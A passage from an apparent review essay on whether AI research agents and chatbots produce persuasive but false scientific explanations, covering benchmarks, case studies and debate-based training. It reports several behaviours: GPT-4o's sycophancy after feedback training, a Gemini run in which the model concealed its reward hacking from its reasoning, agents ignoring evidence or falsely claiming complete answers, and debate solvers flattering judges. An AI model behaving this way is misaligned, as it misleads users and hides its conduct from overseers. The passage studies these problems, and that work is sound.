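The penalty increases as the reading model assigns less probability to the true direction. It is 0.1 if the explanation leads the model to assign that direction a probability of 90%, 1.1 if the model assigns one third to each direction, and 4.6 if it assigns the true one only 1%.

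### What the agents scored

| Explanation | Agreement, easy | Agreement, hard | Penalty, easy | Penalty, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2% | 43.8% | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.50 | 1.88 |
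| Mechanism from another task | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| Blank | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.94 | 2.00 |

The best agent without added tools was GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. Its explanations scored 23 points lower than a verbal statement of the true mechanism on easy tasks and 34 points lower on hard ones. A library of instructions for scientific analysis raised its agreement only slightly, to 64.9% on easy tasks and 50.8% on hard ones. AI-Scientist-v2, a system designed for research, used the same model and did worse. On hard tasks, the other five general-purpose agents scored between 28.7% and 34.0%, lower than a mechanism taken from the wrong task.

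Missing answers explain some of that shortfall. Depending on the agent and its settings, between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks ended without a usable explanation, which the researchers scored as blank. Suppose an agent scored 28.7% on hard tasks and had 86 missing answers. If the missing answers were spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, the explanations it did give for hard tasks would have averaged about 33%. If all 86 were on hard tasks, the average would have been nearly 40%, about the same as the score for a mechanism from the wrong task.

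Agents also overlooked evidence in the data. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using a simple method that looks at how the response varies with each factor separately. A task was easy if this method got seven to nine comparisons out of ten right, and hard if it got four or fewer. On easy tasks, the simple method beat every agent. This comparison favours the method, because tasks were classed as easy only if it did well on them, but it suggests that many explanations left out relationships that a basic analysis would find.

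In a test on 40 tasks, the researchers gave two agents a summary of how the response varied across conditions. The summary contained no new observations but raised agreement by 10 points for both agents. Telling the agents to keep records of their own findings added only about 2 points. A poor explanation in this benchmark can therefore come from poor data analysis as well as poor reasoning about causes.

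### Why a wrong mechanism beats a blank page

A reader given a mechanism from the wrong task predicted the right direction more than twice as often as one given a blank explanation, but the mechanism's penalty was much larger. Accuracy was probably higher with the mechanism because a reader with no explanation tends to predict no change, while a reader given any mechanism predicts rises and falls. Most of the correct answers appear to be rises or falls, so even an irrelevant mechanism often leads to the right direction by luck.

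Some invented numbers come close to the published ones. Suppose a blank page leads the reading model to put 80% on "no change" and 10% on each of the other directions, and "no change" is correct one time in six. The average penalty is

(1/6) × 0.22 + (5/6) × 2.30 = 1.96.

Now suppose an irrelevant mechanism leads it to put 98% on one direction and 1% on each of the others, and it is right 40% of the time. The average penalty is

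0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 4.61 = 2.77.

The irrelevant mechanism makes more correct predictions, but its errors are much more confident. Anyone who acted on its predictions would do worse than someone who knew they had no explanation. A persuasive false mechanism could cause this kind of harm, and a benchmark that counted only correct directions would miss it.

On hard tasks, even GPT-5.6 Sol had a penalty above 1.1, which is the penalty for ignoring the explanation and assigning each direction a probability of one third. Missing answers also inflate this figure, but it suggests that the agents' explanations of hard tasks were often specific and wrong.

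A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because the benchmark can only distinguish mechanisms that predict different results in the chosen comparisons. Coke and sintering, for example, would score the same unless some of the comparisons included a test where their predictions differ. The benchmark also uses simplified mechanisms, so an agent could do well on it and still struggle with a real reactor.

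### Relationships that scientists reported later

Researchers can also take the answer from papers published after a model was trained. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with TruthHypo, a set of 2,024 questions about pairs of genes, chemicals and diseases. For a chemical and a gene, for example, a model has to predict a positive relationship, a negative one or none. The correct relationships come from papers published from 2024 onwards, and at least two papers had to report each one. The models' training data ended before 2024, and the researchers removed pairs that earlier papers had linked.

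A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of pair would be right 41% of the time. The four models tested are all old by now. GPT-4o, the best of them, was right 62% of the time from memory and 67% when it also received older papers and a database of known relationships. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, scored 43% from memory and 40% with the extra material.

About a third of the pairs have no recorded relationship, which tests whether models invent one. Xiong and colleagues scored models by F1, which combines the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links the model finds. Claiming a link for every pair would score 80%. Answering from memory, GPT-4o scored 81% for chemicals and genes, 75% for diseases and genes, and 72% for pairs of genes. But "no relationship" means only that the database didn't list one, so some links counted as false may be real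 ones that nobody has reported.

TruthHypo checks a causal claim but not the mechanism behind it, so a model can get full marks for a correct answer with a false explanation. The researchers also split each explanation into claims and had a model check how many of them the older literature or the database supported. For chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% of the time when more than 80% of the claims in its explanation had support. Checking an explanation's claims against published work therefore gives some information about whether its conclusion is true.

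### Listing every explanation that fits

A model can give the engineer an explanation that fits all the data and still mislead by leaving out the alternatives. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this with puzzles small enough for a computer to list every correct answer. It reports the share of a model's proposals that fit the data (validity), the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal (uniqueness), and the share of correct answers that the model finds (recovery). If the engineer asked for the two explanations that fit the rate curve and the model answered "coke" both times, its validity would be 100% and its recovery 50%.

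In one puzzle, a model is told which parts of a system change when someone disturbs each part, and has to work out how the parts are connected. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes only C. These results would be the same whether A affects C only through B or also acts on C directly.

When few arrangements fitted the data, the best models of 2025 found nearly all of them. When 160 fitted and the models had 160 attempts, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, but the models recovered only 71%, 72% and 58% of the arrangements, respectively. A reviewer who checked one proposal at a time would have found no fault with any of the three models.

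Models also favoured simple answers. In another puzzle, they wrote logical rules that predict a trait in offspring from whether each parent has it. In the hardest version, 98% of GPT-5's valid rules used three logical operators or fewer, and none of the seven models found a correct rule with four or five. This resembles the preference for simplicity in Lombrozo's experiments, but a scientist might reasonably leave out many of the longer rules too. Each parent either has the trait or lacks it, so only 16 patterns of prediction are possible, and many of the longer rules must predict exactly the same results as shorter ones.

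The models' claims about their lists are more worrying. Chen and colleagues gave three models a puzzle with 40 correct rules and asked them to explain their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 rules and Grok-4 found 22, and both said they stopped because that was enough. GPT-4o found nine and claimed to have covered all the possibilities. An engineer who is similarly told that coke is the only mechanism that fits the curve has no reason to measure the particles.

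The researchers also used real yeast data on whether cells survived after scientists disabled one or two of six genes. Each result from disabling two genes reduced the number of rules that could explain the data, but the result for one pair, whose loss killed the cells, reduced it far more than any other.

### Agents that disregard their own results

An agent that can run experiments could settle such questions itself if it uses the results. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems in chemistry, materials science and related fields. In one problem, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, testing the colour of a flame and checking whether solids formed. A simulation based on real chemical equilibria supplied the results, and the sample was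 limited, so wasted tests left less of it for useful ones.

The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' written records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* puts the number of labelled tasks at 619. On 25 records that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 96% of the time, slightly more often than the people's labels matched each other.

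In 68% of the records, the agent at least once obtained a result and continued without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and the figure was 63% for problems that required hypotheses. It revised its view because of contrary evidence in 26% of records, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

Some of these figures sound worse than they are. The 26% is a share of all records, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing contradicted it. Agents ignored results most often in routine work such as setting up simulations (82% of records), and less often when testing hypotheses (60%). Ignoring a result may matter little in routine work. The untested hypotheses are a more serious problem, because a reader could easily mistake one for a finding.

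Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested more directly whether an agent's answer depends on its data. For 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, they made versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the correct answer was missing or pointed to a different answer. In one case, they deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway, as the only option left.

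Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They scored 41% when Zhang and Li also required them to react when the evidence disappeared and to follow it when it was reversed. When the researchers hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents could read the data but often relied on what they already knew.

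That can be sensible. PECAM1 does mark those cells, and a biologist who saw one dataset contradict a well-established fact might suspect the dataset too. But the agent's report would describe an analysis of the data even though the answer came from memory. On a new question, where the agent could only make a plausible guess from memory, the report might look just as convincing.

Agents may revise their beliefs more often when their instructions require it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. A second agent had to record how each piece of evidence changed its confidence in each hypothesis, and its confidence both rose and fell.

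### Explaining things that do not exist

A proposed mechanism is most clearly false when there is nothing real for it to explain. Biologists often end an experiment with a list of genes that became more active together, and want to know what process the genes share. A list of randomly picked genes is a good negative control, because any shared function a model finds in it is probably spurious.

In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) gave five models real gene lists, random lists and lists that were half of each. They asked the models to name each list's shared function with a confidence score, and to answer "System of unrelated proteins" if they had no confidence in any name. GPT-4 gave no name for 87% of the random lists, about as good as the standard statistical method, which found nothing significant in 85%. It gave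 high or medium confidence to 98% of the real lists. GPT-4 was therefore at least seven times as likely to name a function for a real list as for a random one. Gemini Pro and Mixtral, by contrast, confidently named functions for random lists.

A later test had a much worse result. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, asked GPT-4o for up to five functions for each of 4,146 gene lists, and gradually replaced the real genes with random ones. Even when every gene was random, GPT-4o supplied about 99% of the maximum number of functions, and its average confidence fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. With those instructions, neither the presence of an explanation nor the model's stated confidence was much evidence that there was anything to explain.

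Tan and colleagues then checked the proposed functions with a statistical test. It converts descriptions of genes and functions into numbers that represent their meaning, then checks whether the genes on the list are closer to the proposed function than other genes are. The share of proposed functions that passed was 83% for real gene lists, 43% for lists with half the genes replaced, and 6% for random lists. The information needed to reject most of the false explanations was available, but the model's confidence scores did not reflect it.

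The two studies used different models and instructions, so they can't establish why GPT-4 declined so often and GPT-4o almost never did. One likely reason is that asking for up to five functions encourages a model to supply five. If so, a model is more likely to invent an explanation when declining seems less acceptable. If reviewers preferred any named function to "unrelated proteins", training for their approval would teach a model to stop declining, much as training for user satisfaction taught the shopping assistants to stop admitting uncertainty.

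Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, proposes testing AI systems on invented phenomena because no paper explains an effect that never happened, so a system that produces a self-consistent explanation must have reasoned its way to it. The effect would have to be surprising but possible, so that a physicist could imagine a mechanism for it. Abram acknowledges that such a test might reward explanations that sound coherent but contain subtle nonsense, and that a model used to check them could make the same mistakes.

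Physicists have explained non-existent effects too. In 2011, the team running the OPERA detector wrongly reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and a theorist soon published an explanation based on an idea of Einstein's. In 2023, a Korean team wrongly reported that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, and another paper suggested that two known kinds of superconductivity might combine to produce the effect.

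It is reasonable to work out what could cause an effect that might be real, and the explanation may suggest a test, so the theorists weren't necessarily gullible. As Abram puts it, theory can be richer than the world, since anyone willing to change enough assumptions can explain something that doesn't exist. These cases show that a coherent mechanism, even one written by an expert, is weak evidence that an effect is real. They also show that such explanations can arise without approval training.

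Researchers could instead use an invented phenomenon to test whether a system questions if the effect is real. They could give an agent a false report that a catalyst becomes more active as its particles merge, and award marks for asking whether anyone had repeated the measurement. They would also have to include surprising effects that are real, or a system could score well by doubting everything.

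### Errors that nobody rated for persuasiveness

All these benchmarks measure how often models are wrong or ignore evidence. None compares models before and after approval training, and none includes human ratings of how persuasive the explanations it marked as true or false were. A model that scores 49% might be writing explanations that any chemist would reject, or ones that most chemists would accept.

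TruthHypo came closest to filling this gap. In a separate part of the study, two experts compared 54 pairs of hypotheses and chose the one they thought more likely to be true. They chose the one with more support in the literature 59% of the time. Xiong and colleagues report this result as significant, but chance could explain it. Those hypotheses had no answer key, so the experts' choices show only what they found plausible. No expert rated the models' answers to the 2,024 questions that did have an answer key.

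MechHypoBench also used human reviewers, but they rated the quality of the tasks, not the agents' explanations. Having experts rate the explanations would be difficult because the benchmark removes much of the vocabulary that identifies each subject. This keeps agents from relying on memory, but it also removes details that might persuade a chemist or help one spot a mistake. Researchers would have to restore the original terms before showing the explanations to experts, and check that the new wording didn't change what each explanation predicts.

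## Observations of deployed models and AI research systems

Some problems become apparent only after a company releases a model or a journal publishes a paper. These cases involve real users and real research, but they rarely include the comparison needed to isolate the effect of approval training.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

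OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

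A new signal can have this effect even if the main one stays exactly the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If feedback makes up a tenth of the total reward, the candid answer leads by

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points.

If feedback has a weight of 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

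Approval training was therefore a likely cause, but probably not the only one. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. In its first statement, reproduced in the company forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI put more of the blame on feedback, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training the same model with and without the new signal would have separated that signal's effect from those of the other changes, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

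The review before launch failed for a related reason. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, though none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company followed the users' judgment and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI had used user approval in both training the model and deciding whether the training had worked, so the review could miss a bias in what users like. A developer who trained a model on chemists' ratings and then tested it by asking chemists how much they liked its explanations would have the same problem.

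OpenAI caught the problem within days, partly because excessive flattery is easy to notice. An engineer who accepted a false explanation of why a catalyst slowed down would probably not complain, because they would not know it was false.

### A penalty that changed the wording

Developers read models' reasoning traces to catch reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for hacking to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

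Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model first used 100 hacks in a batch of tasks and didn't mention about 11 of them. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, it ended up using 126 and didn't mention about 46. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only hacking words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

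The wording probably changed so much because a model can avoid this kind of penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing the words that reveal them, and the second may be easier to learn. In a similar run that Google did after removing the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

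The missing words concerned the model's own conduct, so this was a failure of faithfulness, and nobody accepted a false claim about the world. The training also differed from the usual approval training, because the penalty was for shortcuts and no reviewer was choosing between explanations. But if reviewers marked down explanations that included the statement "nobody has measured the particles", a model might similarly drop that statement long before it learned to request the measurement. Google cites the incident to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

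### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, a research system built on Gemini models, uses an AI judge's approval to select scientific hypotheses. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, one AI agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another reviews them. A ranking agent then compares them in pairs, often by staging a debate, and the winners gain Elo points. (On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning the next comparison.) Another agent rewrites the top-rated hypotheses, and the system continues to review and compare them.

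The rewriting agent can add supporting details from the literature, which may bring in new information. It can also draw analogies and simplify the hypothesis for clarity, which might make it more appealing without making it more likely to be true. Gottweis and colleagues tested some of the safeguards by removing them. They found that web search kept the reviewing agent from letting through ideas that seemed novel but were implausible, and that the debates made the ranking less sensitive to the order in which the judge read two hypotheses.

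As part of their evidence that rank tracks quality, Gottweis and colleagues report that ratings rose steadily as the system worked on 203 research goals. The system computes those ratings itself, and they note that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth". The rise shows that later hypotheses were better at winning the tournament, which could be because they were better science or because they suited the judge better.

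They also asked biomedical experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals the experts had set. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The experts' preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings, but Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions would need larger studies. The experts also scored novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09), but a false hypothesis could score well on both.

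The laboratory tests are better evidence, because a cell culture can't be persuaded.

| What Co-Scientist proposed | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring) | 3 | 2 |

According to one figure caption in the paper, experiments verified all the hypotheses, but the text reports these five failures. The system also proposed seven drug combinations. Five were synergistic in one leukaemia cell line, meaning the drugs worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Three were synergistic in another line.

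Even the successes were partial. KIRA6, the one new leukaemia drug that worked, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at an eighteenth of the dose that non-leukaemia cells required. Two of the other three leukaemia lines required a higher dose than the non-leukaemia cells did. Killing cancer cells in a dish also does not confirm a drug's proposed mechanism, since the drug may kill them in some other way. In discussing Co-Scientist, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly warns that people can mistake an idea worth testing for a broader discovery.

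Co-Scientist's most impressive result was an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among different species of bacteria. A research group had already found the mechanism experimentally but had not yet published it. Given only minimal background, Co-Scientist took two days to produce its top-ranked hypothesis, which matched the group's finding that the DNA interacts with the tails of many different phages (viruses that infect bacteria). This shows that a tournament with an AI judge can rank a correct mechanism first, but not how often it does.

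None of these experiments tested whether rank predicts success. Experts picked the leukaemia drugs and liver targets from among the system's top proposals, so no low-ranked proposals were tested. Six of 11 is an encouraging rate, but the system's judge, the experts' choices and the large number of drugs that harm cancer cells in a dish could all have contributed to it. Having researchers who didn't know the ranks test some low-ranked candidates too would show how much the tournament improved the selection.

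The tournament selects and rewrites text without retraining the underlying model, so the model was not trained on approval of its hypotheses. However, selecting among many candidates carries a similar risk. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human and experimental feedback could improve the system later. These would be very different rewards, because an experiment can refute a hypothesis that every expert likes.

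### An audit of Kosmos

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report a relatively rare check on a system's individual statements. Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers before it writes its reports.

The researchers asked expert scientists to verify 102 statements from three reports. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves and then mark each statement as supported or refuted.

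| Kind of statement | Accurate | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages. Because there were only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The accuracy gap between interpretation and data analysis is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

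Mechanistic explanations depend on interpretation, so the overall figure of 79.4% makes them look safer than they are. Suppose a conclusion needs one correct analysis, one correct claim from the literature and one correct interpretation, and errors in the three are independent. The chance that all three are right is

0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 = 41%.

A reader who reran the code and looked up the citation would usually find no problem with either, and might then trust the interpretation too much.

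In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. Its results for the 15 most affected chemicals were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and tried to rule out the rival explanation that they were making new ones. But the data included only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and the amounts alone could not show which process had produced them. Mitchener and colleagues say that this part of the conclusion cannot be definitive. The human scientists had also favoured recycling, so the weakness was not unique to the AI.

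For another result, on the order in which proteins change in Alzheimer's disease, the researchers chose between versions of Kosmos's account partly by how coherent they were. They compared reports from the 8th and 35th rounds of the run and thought that the earlier one presented "a more cohesive narrative". They wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and Kosmos produced a final report from those summaries and the analyses from all 35 rounds. To check one of its claims, they had the system's data-analysis agent test it five times on the same data, and all five runs supported it. Because the runs used the same agent and dataset, they are much closer to one check than to five. The agent also found support for the broader trend in separate data from human neurons, which is stronger evidence. None of this suggests that the finding is false.

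Mitchener and colleagues attribute the weak interpretations to Kosmos's tendency to conflate statistical significance with scientific value. The experts also noticed that Kosmos tended to overstate its claims. Training for approval is at most a possible cause, because the paper does not describe rewarding Kosmos for experts' approval and the audit did not cover how its underlying language models were trained.

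That may change, because Mitchener and colleagues expect that further training could bring the system's "scientific taste" closer to that of experts. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did about six months of their own work, and that longer runs produced more valuable findings. If such judgments became the training reward, repeating the audit before and after training would show whether the interpretations had become more accurate or only more appealing to scientists.

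### Enzyme predictions that passed review

Reviewers can miss errors even when nobody has trained a model to please them, as happened with a published study of enzymes. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes the case. Researchers trained a neural network on millions of enzymes with known functions, then used it to predict the functions of about 450 *E. coli* enzymes that they believed were uncharacterized. They tested three randomly chosen predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were correct. *Nature Communications*, a well-regarded peer-reviewed journal, published the results.

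The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of those three more than a decade earlier. The network had assigned the gene yciO the same function as a related gene, TsaC. She knew this was wrong, because *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when yciO is present and unusually active. The laboratory test had detected some of the predicted activity, but it was more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. Related enzymes often share traces of an activity, so finding a trace could not show that the two genes do the same job. Checking that required testing whether yciO could keep the bacterium alive without TsaC.

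She and her colleagues then reviewed the other predictions. They found that 135 were not new, because UniProt, the public database behind the training data, already listed them. Another 148 were implausibly repetitive, with the same highly specific function appearing as many as 12 times. Some were wrong for reasons a specialist would see at once. For example, the network predicted that one gene helps make mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* does not produce.

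The 135 predicted functions that UniProt already lists may well be correct, so they undermine the claim of novelty more than the claim of accuracy. The repeated functions are the ones most likely to be false. A database search would have flagged the first group, and a count of repeated labels the second, without any new experiment.

The three successful tests would have been weak support even if all had been sound. If only half of the network's predictions were right, three chosen at random would all pass one time in eight.

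The network learned from labelled enzymes, not reviewer approval, and it produced only labels, with no explanation that could persuade reviewers. The case therefore shows only that peer reviewers can accept a large set of false claims when the method looks standard and none of them knows the particular enzymes. It can't show whether a persuasive explanation would have made them more likely to do so. Thomas adds that wrong functions are already entering databases such as UniProt, where they can become training data for later models.

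### Why known cases cannot give a rate

A list of known cases contains only the errors that somebody caught. Suppose users accept 1,000 false explanations from one model and 100 from another, and people later expose 1% of the first model's and 10% of the second's. Each model then has ten known failures, although the first misled its users ten times as often. People catch fewer false explanations when those explanations are more convincing, so training that made them more persuasive could shorten the list.

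People also choose which cases to publish. Developers announce a new research system with its best discoveries, as Google and Edison Scientific did, while critics write about the most embarrassing mistakes. De Crécy-Lagard found the enzyme errors because she knew one of the three randomly chosen genes well. If the researchers had drawn three other genes, the paper might still be considered sound.

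The Kosmos audit comes closest to measuring a rate, because the experts checked statements regardless of whether anyone had complained about them. But the statements came from only three reports, which the developers had chosen as representative. To learn how often scientists accept false mechanisms from a deployed model, researchers would need to randomly sample the explanations its users had accepted and run a test on each that could distinguish the proposed mechanism from alternatives. To attribute the result to approval training, they would also need the same figure for a version of the model trained without it.

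## Trials of changes to review and to training rewards

Developers can try to make persuasive falsehoods less rewarding by changing what reviewers see or what earns the reward. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on reading questions, mathematics and code, where they know the right answers. None of these trials measured whether reviewers accept fewer false mechanistic explanations, and some of the ideas most relevant to mechanisms are still proposals.

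### Letting a second model argue back

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone would recognize it when the opposing model pointed it out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early success with debate. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. The debaters could read it, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single model that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help. The corresponding figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

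Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by having each model draft up to 16 arguments and use the one most likely to win the judge's approval. This made AI judges more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when one model argued alone. Selecting a lone model's arguments for the judge's approval closely resembles approval training, so the drop in accuracy is more evidence of the danger. The improvement in debates suggests that an opponent can reverse this effect.

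The debaters in that experiment had information the judge lacked. Debate helps less reliably when the judge can already see all the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model acted as judge. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference.

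The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just noting them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit, so further rounds of argument may not be worth running.

A critic could help the engineer by pointing out that merged particles (sintering) would produce the same rate curve as coke. But neither model can supply the particle sizes. If the rules make one model argue for coke and the other for sintering, the judge may favor whichever model argues better.

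In the largest recent test on people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate about it, and chose again. The result was modest, with accuracy rising from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single model instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

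These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started lower. The trial shows that people learned something from the debates, but it is weak evidence that debate works better than a single adviser.

Results for AI judges conflict. In Carro and colleagues' trial, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates on disputed factual claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

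### Debate as a training reward

These experiments added a debate to the review of existing models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model. At each step, a Gemini model solved a mathematics problem, and the same model then acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker, fixed judge read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

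Without the critic, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. The solver learned to add comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The comparable figures were 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

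The method had drawbacks. Training took more steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because half of the training went into the critic. In early runs, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was criticising.

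Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions at once and asking which was better. The model exploited this reward faster than the reward based on single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Approval training usually relies on such comparisons.

A more elaborate form of debate failed when Guan and Hou tested it in *When Debate Fails* (2026). One model broke a claim into smaller claims, a second estimated the probability of each, and the first chose which to examine next. In theory, this keeps a dishonest model from hiding an error in a part that is hard to check. In practice, the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or stopped giving useful information. They had only about a billion parameters, so larger models might do better, although Guan and Hou doubt that size fully explains the failure.

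### A card for every mechanism

McCormick proposes another change to what reviewers see, a "mechanism card" to accompany every mechanistic claim. The card would list the assumptions about how the system works and how the measurements relate to it, distinguish what the evidence establishes from what it leaves open, and name at least one result that would refute the claim.

A card for the slowing catalyst might look like this.

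| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Coke deposits alone halved the reaction rate |
| Assumptions about the mechanism | The rate is proportional to the exposed metal surface, and the catalyst lost no metal |
| Assumptions about the measurement | Temperature and gas mix stayed constant, so a lower rate means a less active catalyst |
| What the curve establishes | The exposed metal surface has halved |
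| Rivals it cannot exclude | The particles doubled in diameter, or deposits and particle growth both contributed |
| Refuting result | The particles have grown, according to measurements before anyone burns off the deposits |

Writing out the rivals reveals how many there are. If deposits cover a fraction θ of the surface and the particles have grown from diameter d₀ to d, every combination that satisfies

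(1 − θ) × d₀/d = ½

fits the final rate. For example, deposits could cover a third of the surface while the particles grew by a third (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2). The equation also shows why the proposed test is useful. Once the engineer has measured d, only one value of θ remains, provided the card's assumptions hold.

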